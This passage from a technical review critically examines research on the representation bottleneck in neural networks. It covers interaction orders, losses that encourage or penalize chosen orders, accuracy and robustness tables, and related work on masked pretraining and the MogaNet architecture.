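The expected strength curve is therefore a symmetrical U. For 12 variables, the middle is at about 0.06 of the ends.

In the image experiments, the researchers averaged only 100 sampled contexts. If the scores were random, the value at every order between the two ends would then be about a tenth of the value at the ends. Across the 13 orders that Deng and colleagues measured, $J^{(m)}$ would be about 4.2 at each end and 0.42 everywhere else.

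A U-shape is therefore not enough to show that training favours some orders over others. Whenever joint effects differ in sign between contexts, averaging over more contexts makes the result smaller. But real networks, unlike tables of random numbers, tend to give similar scores to similar inputs. Their measured strength also stays high over a range of low orders, whereas random scores would produce a sudden drop right after order 0. So the calculation doesn't show how much of the dip in real networks comes from cancellation.

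Two more measurements would help to answer that. One is the average size of $\Delta v(i,j,S)$ at each order, with the absolute value taken before averaging over contexts. For random scores this is the same at every order, so a clear dip at the middle orders in a real network would be evidence of weaker joint effects there. The other is the strength curve computed with 1,000 contexts instead of 100. For random scores on 256 patches, the unnormalized middle values would fall by a factor of about three, while for a network with consistent middle-order interactions they would change little.

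### Contextual variability

In the extended version, Deng and colleagues call the number of possible contexts, $u(m)=\binom{n-2}{m}$, contextual variability. They present it as the bottleneck's fundamental cause, one the 2022 paper had not identified. The formula is the same as before, except that $u(m)$ replaces the binomial coefficient.

The paper also adds a corollary that learning strength decreases as contextual variability increases. This is not quite true of its formula. With 12 variables, order 2 has 45 contexts and a relative strength of 0.12, while order 10 has a single context and a relative strength of 0.09. The corollary holds only if we ignore the weight $w^{(m)}$.

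The intuition behind the concept is more promising than the definition. Deng and colleagues give the example of a bird, where middle-order contexts may show only the tail, a fragment of the body or patches of background. They argue that these contexts give gradients that point in inconsistent directions, while contexts at low and high orders are few and similar. But similar contexts need not be few. With 256 patches, there are about $2\times10^{21}$ contexts even at the low order of 13.

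Two random contexts of order 13 are still fairly similar, differing in the visibility of about 25 patches. The number is about 127 at the middle order and about 21 at order 243. If similar contexts produce similar gradients, cancellation should be strongest in the middle and change gradually with order, which is closer to the measured curves than a drop to $10^{-38}$. This would be a more plausible theory of the bottleneck, but it requires dropping the assumption that gradients are independent, since independent gradients agree no more for two nearly identical contexts than for two unrelated ones. It would also require measuring how quickly gradients diverge as contexts become less similar.

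The abstract of the extended version attributes the difficulty of middle orders to "large gradient variance", which is misleading. In the theorem, the gradient for a single context has the same variance $\sigma^2$ at every order, and the averaged gradient has variance $\sigma^2/u(m)$, which is smallest in the middle. The averaged gradient is weak at middle orders because many contributions cancel. In the 2022 measurements on ResNet-18, the spread for single contexts is largest at $0.95n$, which is not a middle order.

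### Learning patterns of different sizes

Later work from the same laboratory seems to conflict with the bottleneck. In *Towards the Difficulty for a Deep Neural Network to Learn Concepts* (2023), Liu, Deng and colleagues argue that learning gets steadily harder as complexity increases and does not become easy again at the highest complexity. They measure complexity by order, the number of variables in a Harsanyi pattern, whose effect appears only when all of its variables are visible.

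Their argument concerns noise in the data. They write a pattern's effect as a sum of terms, each a product with at least one factor for every variable in the pattern. Small random changes to the input make every factor fluctuate, and the fluctuations multiply. For the simplest term of a pattern with $k$ variables, the variance is

$$\Big(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\Big)^{k}-1,$$

where $\sigma$ is now the standard deviation of the noise and $\tau$ is the distance that masking moves a variable. If the noise is half as large as that distance, the variance is 0.25 for one variable, 1.4 for four and 8.3 for ten. If the noise is much smaller, the growth is close to linear until patterns become very large.

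Liu and colleagues give only a rough argument for extending this result to a pattern's whole effect, but they also tested the extension by adding noise to the inputs of image classifiers and of networks trained on tabular data. The variance of a pattern's effect rose roughly exponentially with the pattern's size, and the effect became less stable relative to its average strength. They conclude that networks learn small patterns more easily because those patterns change the score in a consistent direction across samples. In 2024, Junpeng Zhang and colleagues, also from the laboratory, reported that during training networks first weaken patterns of middle and large size, and then learn patterns of gradually increasing size.

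The change in the meaning of "order" alone makes these findings compatible with a U-shaped curve. In the score $x_1x_2(1-x_3-x_4)$, where each variable is 1 when visible and 0 when hidden, the largest patterns have three variables. The interaction between variables 1 and 2 is 1 when neither of the other variables is visible, 0 when one is, and −1 when both are, so its absolute size falls from 1 to 0 and then returns to 1. A network can therefore show a bottleneck, including strong high-order interactions, without learning any large patterns.

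The explanations are harder to reconcile than the findings. The Harsanyi dividend of a pattern containing a pair and $t$ other variables is an alternating sum of the pair's joint effects in $2^t$ contexts. If gradients are independent across all contexts and have equal variance, as in Theorem 1, the gradient of this dividend has a typical size of $2^{t/2}\sigma$. Every dividend enters $v(N)$ with a weight of 1. By the theorem's own reasoning, training should therefore push hardest on the largest patterns, and push 32 times harder on a pattern with ten variables besides the pair than on the pair alone. The laboratory's later studies find that large patterns are the hard ones to learn. If they are right, either the assumptions about the gradients are wrong or the size of a push is a poor guide to what a network learns. The proof of the bottleneck needs the assumptions to hold and the size of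 a push to be a good guide.

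## Training networks to use chosen orders

If ordinary training does little to strengthen middle-order interactions, a different loss might do more. In the 2022 paper, Deng and colleagues designed two extra loss terms, one to strengthen interactions in a chosen range of orders and one to weaken them. Networks trained with these terms show whether strong middle-order interactions are possible and give some evidence of what each range of orders contributes.

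### A signal from two masked inputs

Both losses compare two masked versions of the same input. Choose a random set $S_1$ containing a share $r_1$ of the $n$ variables, then add random variables until the set, now called $S_2$, contains a larger share $r_2$. The signal is

$$\Delta u(r_1,r_2)=\mathbb{E}_{S_1\subset S_2}\Big[v(S_2)-\frac{r_2}{r_1}\,v(S_1)\Big].$$

The factor $r_2/r_1$ removes the effects of single variables. If we apply the decomposition of $v(N)$ to smaller sets, the average score with $k$ random variables visible is

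$$\bar v(k)=v(\emptyset)+k\,\bar\mu+\sum_{m=0}^{k-2}(k-1-m)\,\bar I^{(m)},$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average single effect and $\bar I^{(m)}$ the average interaction of order $m$. The single effects grow in proportion to $k$, so they cancel when we subtract $r_2/r_1$ times the smaller set's score. The interactions don't cancel, because their weights don't grow in proportion to $k$. Theorem 2 of the paper gives what is left:

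$$\Delta u(r_1,r_2)=\Big(1-\frac{r_2}{r_1}\Big)v(\emptyset)+\sum_{m=0}^{n-2}\sum_{i\neq j}\tilde w^{(m)}I^{(m)}(i,j),$$

$$\tilde w^{(m)}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\begin{cases}(r_2/r_1-1)(m+1), & m\le r_1n-2\\ r_2n-m-1, & r_1n-2<m\le r_2n-2\\ 0, & m>r_2n-2.\end{cases}$$

With $n=100$, $r_1=0.3$ and $r_2=0.7$, the weights are as follows, multiplied by $n(n-1)=9{,}900$ for readability:

| Order $m$ | 0 | 9 | 19 | 29 | 39 | 49 | 59 | 68 | 69 and above |
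|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight × 9,900 | 1.3 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

The weights peak just below $r_1n$ and reach zero just below $r_2n$. About 44% of the total weight is on orders below 30, and only 14% is on orders of 50 or more, so the signal doesn't isolate the range from $0.3n$ to $0.7n$. In the extended version, Deng and colleagues write that the subtraction "cancels out all interactions shared by both subsets", but their theorem gives positive weights to the orders that both subsets contain.

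We can also read $\Delta u$ from the average scores at two sizes. When $v(\emptyset)=0$, $\Delta u$ is zero if the score rises in proportion to the number of visible variables, and positive if the score at 70 visible variables is more than 7/3 of the score at 30. It therefore measures how far the score curve bends upwards.

### The encouraging and penalizing losses

For a classifier, we compute $\Delta u$ separately for every class, using the network's logits (its raw class scores). The softmax function then turns these values into probabilities that add up to 1. The encouraging loss $L^+(r_1,r_2)$ is the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the true label, so it is small when $\Delta u$ alone identifies the right class. The penalizing loss $L^-(r_1,r_2)$ is the negative entropy of the same probabilities. It is smallest when they are all equal, which makes $\Delta u$ useless for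 classification. The full loss is

$$L=L_{\text{classification}}+\lambda_1L^++\lambda_2L^-,$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of each term. The first term still uses intact inputs.

In the image experiments, low-order networks use $L^-(0.7,1)$, middle-order networks use $L^+(0.3,0.7)$, and high-order networks use $L^-(0,0.5)$. The strength is 1, except for low-order VGG networks on Tiny-ImageNet, where it is 0.1. The high-order setting would require dividing by zero, so Deng and colleagues replace $\Delta u$ with $v(S_2)-v(\emptyset)$ for those networks. Unlike $\Delta u$, this difference doesn't cancel the single effects, so the loss penalizes them too.

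The losses changed the measured curves in the intended directions. With AlexNet on Tiny-ImageNet, $L^+$ raised the interaction strength between $r_1n$ and $r_2n$, and $L^-$ lowered it. A larger $\lambda$ had a larger effect. In the extended version, a network trained with both $L^+(0.2,0.4)$ and $L^+(0.6,0.8)$ has a curve with two peaks. This control is better than Theorem 2 suggests, since the weights cover all orders up to nearly $r_2n$. The theorem gives the composition of the signal but doesn't predict which interactions the network will change to reduce the loss.

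Each update needs extra runs on masked inputs, so training takes longer. For 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, AlexNet took 0.46 hours with normal training, 1.36 with $L^+$ and 1.27 with $L^-$. On Tiny-ImageNet, training took roughly three times as long for VGG-16 and about twice as long for AlexNet.

### Middle orders at little cost in accuracy

The table gives test accuracy in percent for all six combinations of architecture and dataset. The Tiny-ImageNet networks were trained on 50 of the dataset's 200 classes.

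| Network and dataset | Normal | Low-order | Middle-order | High-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 88.52 | 86.97 | 86.65 | 88.68 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 90.50 | 89.99 | 90.29 | 90.84 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 90.61 | 89.74 | 90.03 | 90.79 |
| AlexNet, Tiny-ImageNet | 56.00 | 58.68 | 53.88 | 56.12 |
| VGG-16, Tiny-ImageNet | 56.16 | 55.60 | 55.84 | 55.36 |
| VGG-19, Tiny-ImageNet | 52.56 | 55.04 | 53.36 | 53.28 |

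Middle-order networks are 0.2 to 2.1 points less accurate than normal ones in five of the six cases and more accurate in the sixth. The results have no error bars, so the smaller differences may be noise. Still, these architectures can have strong middle-order interactions and classify nearly as well, so the bottleneck is a tendency of ordinary training rather than a limit on what the networks can represent.

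Deng and colleagues conclude that a network doesn't need low- and high-order interactions to classify images. The experiment doesn't establish this, because $L^+$ only changes the balance between orders, and the middle-order networks still have both. The results also give no reason to think that the usual dip in the middle orders harms accuracy, since raising those orders slightly lowered accuracy in most cases.

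The accuracies may also be similar because the losses change how a network responds to masked images, while the accuracy test uses intact ones. For example, $L^-(0,0.5)$ trains a network to give no class an advantage when half the image is hidden. A network could learn this and still process intact images much as before, which would explain why high-order networks have a very different strength curve but almost the same accuracy.

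### Fit and generalization

In the extended version, Deng and colleagues argue that low-order networks fit the training data less closely but generalize better, and that high-order networks do the reverse. They compare the training loss, the first number in each cell below, with the gap between training and test loss, the second number.

| Network and dataset | Low-order | Normal | High-order |
|---|---|---|---|
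| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.093 / 0.384 | 0.004 / 0.580 | 0.004 / 0.761 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.059 / 0.396 | 0.002 / 0.507 | 0.002 / 0.614 |
| AlexNet, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.188 / 1.66 | 0.016 / 2.76 | 0.027 / 2.88 |
| VGG-16, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.226 / 1.75 | 0.006 / 2.98 | 0.011 / 3.35 |

The claim about low-order networks holds in all four cases. High-order networks have the largest gaps, but they don't fit the images better than normal networks. Their training losses are the same as those of normal networks on CIFAR-10 and slightly higher on Tiny-ImageNet. The evidence for a better fit comes from tabular data, where the training accuracy of high-order networks approaches 100% while their validation loss rises.

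A network with a smaller gap between training and test loss can still be less accurate. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, adding the gap to the training loss gives a test loss of about 0.48 for the low-order network and 0.58 for the normal one, but in the 2022 results, which used the same settings, the low-order network was 1.6 points less accurate. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a network can have a lower test loss just because it is less confident when it is wrong.

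The loss used for low-order networks may also reduce overfitting by training them to recognize partly hidden images. This explanation is our own and does not come from the papers. $L^-(0.7,1)$ is smallest when the differences between class logits with 70% of the patches visible are 0.7 times those for the intact image. The classification loss trains the network to clearly favour the right class on the intact image, so the two losses together train it to recognize images with 30% of their patches hidden. Hiding random parts of training images is a standard way to reduce overfitting. To separate this effect from that of interaction order, we could compare low-order networks with networks trained normally on images with 30% of the patches hidden.

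### Structure, or familiarity with the masks

Deng and colleagues also tested whether high-order networks rely more on the arrangement of an object's parts. They hid patches either by random masking, which leaves scattered patches visible, or by centre masking, which hides the outer patches and leaves one connected region in the middle. They plotted accuracy against the share of patches left visible and used the area between the two curves to measure sensitivity to structure. In further tests, they put the connected region at a random position so that the result wouldn't depend on objects being in the centre.

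High-order networks had the largest area, and their accuracy was much lower under random masking. Low-order networks showed little difference on CIFAR-10, and on Tiny-ImageNet they were more accurate with scattered patches than with a central region. Middle-order networks fell in between. Deng and colleagues conclude that high-order interactions are mainly responsible for encoding structure.

However, the training losses alone could produce much of this pattern, though this too is the present report's analysis. High-order networks were trained to be unsure when a random half of the image was hidden, so their low accuracy under random masking may partly reflect that training. A connected region looks different from scattered pieces, so the learned uncertainty may not carry over to it. Low-order networks were instead rewarded for recognizing randomly masked images, and they do relatively well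 on those.

A test without blank patches would avoid the problem. For instance, we could cut each image into tiles and shuffle them, which would keep every tile visible but destroy the arrangement. If high-order networks then lost much more accuracy than normal networks, that would be better evidence that high-order networks depend on structure.

### Resistance to adversarial attacks

An adversarial attack changes an input slightly to cause a wrong answer. Deng and colleagues attacked the tabular networks with projected gradient descent, which searches step by step for harmful changes within a fixed limit. The table gives the percentage of records the networks still classified correctly.

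| Network and dataset | Low-order | Normal | Middle-order | High-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five layers, census | 42.40 | 38.22 | 15.93 | 7.31 |
| Eight layers, census | 44.65 | 39.33 | 18.10 | 2.02 |
| Five layers, commercials | 29.76 | 27.01 | 23.70 | 22.00 |
| Eight layers, commercials | 28.86 | 25.92 | 22.55 | 20.58 |

The ranking is the same in every row, and the differences on the census data are large. But these networks were trained with different settings from the image networks of the same names. The low-order ones combine $L^+(0,0.5)$ with $L^-(0.6,1)$, both at strength 10. The middle-order ones use $L^+(0.3,0.7)$ at strength 10, and the high-order ones combine $L^+(0.6,1)$ with $L^-(0,0.5)$ at strength 1. The extended version reprints the results without mentioning these differences in its main text, and merges the results with those from the image networks into a single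 profile for each type of network. No network in these experiments was tested for both structure and robustness, so the evidence for the supposed trade-off between the two comes from different networks trained on different kinds of data.

In that version, Deng and colleagues attribute adversarial vulnerability mainly to high-order interactions. The middle-order results don't fit that explanation well. Normal networks already have strong high-order interactions on tabular data, yet encouraging middle orders cut the five-layer census network's adversarial accuracy from 38% to 16%. Perhaps $L^+$ itself makes networks easier to attack, because it rewards large changes in the score when some of the columns change.

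The 2022 paper also reports evidence from normally trained image classifiers. Attacks on ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet pictures changed high-order interactions a lot and low-order ones very little. The masking could explain this too. Hiding 95% of the patches hides about 95% of the attack's changes, because each masked patch gets the same average colour as before the attack. The attack is also optimized against the intact image, which is most similar to the masked images used to measure the highest orders.

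### Masked pretraining

Other researchers have tried to strengthen middle orders without these losses. *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling* proposes A2MIM, a form of masked image modelling that hides 60% of each image and fills the gaps with the average colour. A2MIM also adds a learned marker for hidden patches inside the network, and a loss on the image's spatial frequencies, which describe how quickly brightness and colour vary across it.

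The paper first compares networks that had masked pretraining with networks trained from scratch, on 100 ImageNet classes. Pretraining strengthened interactions of orders from about $0.05n$ to $0.5n$ in ViT-S, a small vision transformer, and from about $0.1n$ to $0.55n$ in the convolutional ResNet-50. On the full ImageNet, A2MIM strengthened interactions of orders between $0.2n$ and $0.6n$ more than SimMIM, the simpler method it builds on.

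Accuracy improved as well. ViT-S reached 82.1% with A2MIM, against 81.7% with SimMIM and 79.9% from scratch. For ResNet-50 the figures were 80.4%, 79.9% and 79.8%. The paper credits better middle-order interactions, but several of its own results make that doubtful:

- Pretraining strengthened similar ranges of orders in both architectures, yet A2MIM's gain over training from scratch was 2.2 points for ViT-S and only 0.6 for ResNet-50.
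- SimMIM gave ResNet-50 a more balanced strength curve than contrastive pretraining, which trains a network to represent altered versions of one image alike. But after 100 epochs of pretraining, SimMIM led to 78.2% accuracy and the contrastive method MoCoV3 to 78.7%.
- SparK, which makes convolutional networks skip the hidden areas, was more accurate than A2MIM on all seven convolutional networks in the comparison. For ResNet-50 it reached 80.6%.

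The frequency loss is the part of A2MIM aimed most directly at middle orders, and it seems to help. For ViT-S on 100 classes, it raised accuracy from 85.27% to 86.41%. However, the paper treats medium spatial frequencies as equivalent to middle-order interactions without deriving a link. An edge inside a single patch can contain medium frequencies without requiring any interaction between patches.

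Pretraining on masked images could also explain part of the change in the curve. About 40% of each image is visible during pretraining, within the range where interaction strength rises, and the pretrained networks keep more of their accuracy when patches are hidden.

### A change of architecture

*MogaNet* changes the network itself. Its main block applies three sets of filters in parallel, with short, medium and long reach across the image, and uses learned gates to control how much of each result passes on. A second module redistributes information among the network's channels, which are its separate maps of image features. The paper associates the three reaches with low, middle and high orders. This correspondence is loose at best, because a filter's reach is a distance across the image, whereas order is a number of visible patches.

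This matters less because the measured curve does change. The small version's middle-order strength rises when the designers add the main block, and again when they add the channel module. Its ImageNet accuracy rises from 82.2% for the baseline to 83.4% with both. The complete small network has 25 million parameters and is more accurate than ConvNeXt-T (82.1%, 29 million) and SLaK-T (82.5%, 30 million), which uses filters 51 pixels wide. The largest version matches ConvNeXt-XL's 87.8% with about half as many parameters.

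The paper says this efficiency is "probably" due to middle-order interactions. The hedge is appropriate because the new modules also change what the filters can detect and how features combine. Either change could improve accuracy and alter the curve as a side effect.

A better test would keep the architecture and data fixed and change only the strength of the middle orders. Deng and colleagues' middle-order networks come closer to such a test, although the loss used to train them also involves masked images. Most of these networks were slightly less accurate than normal ones, so it is hard to attribute the gains of A2MIM or MogaNet to stronger middle orders alone.
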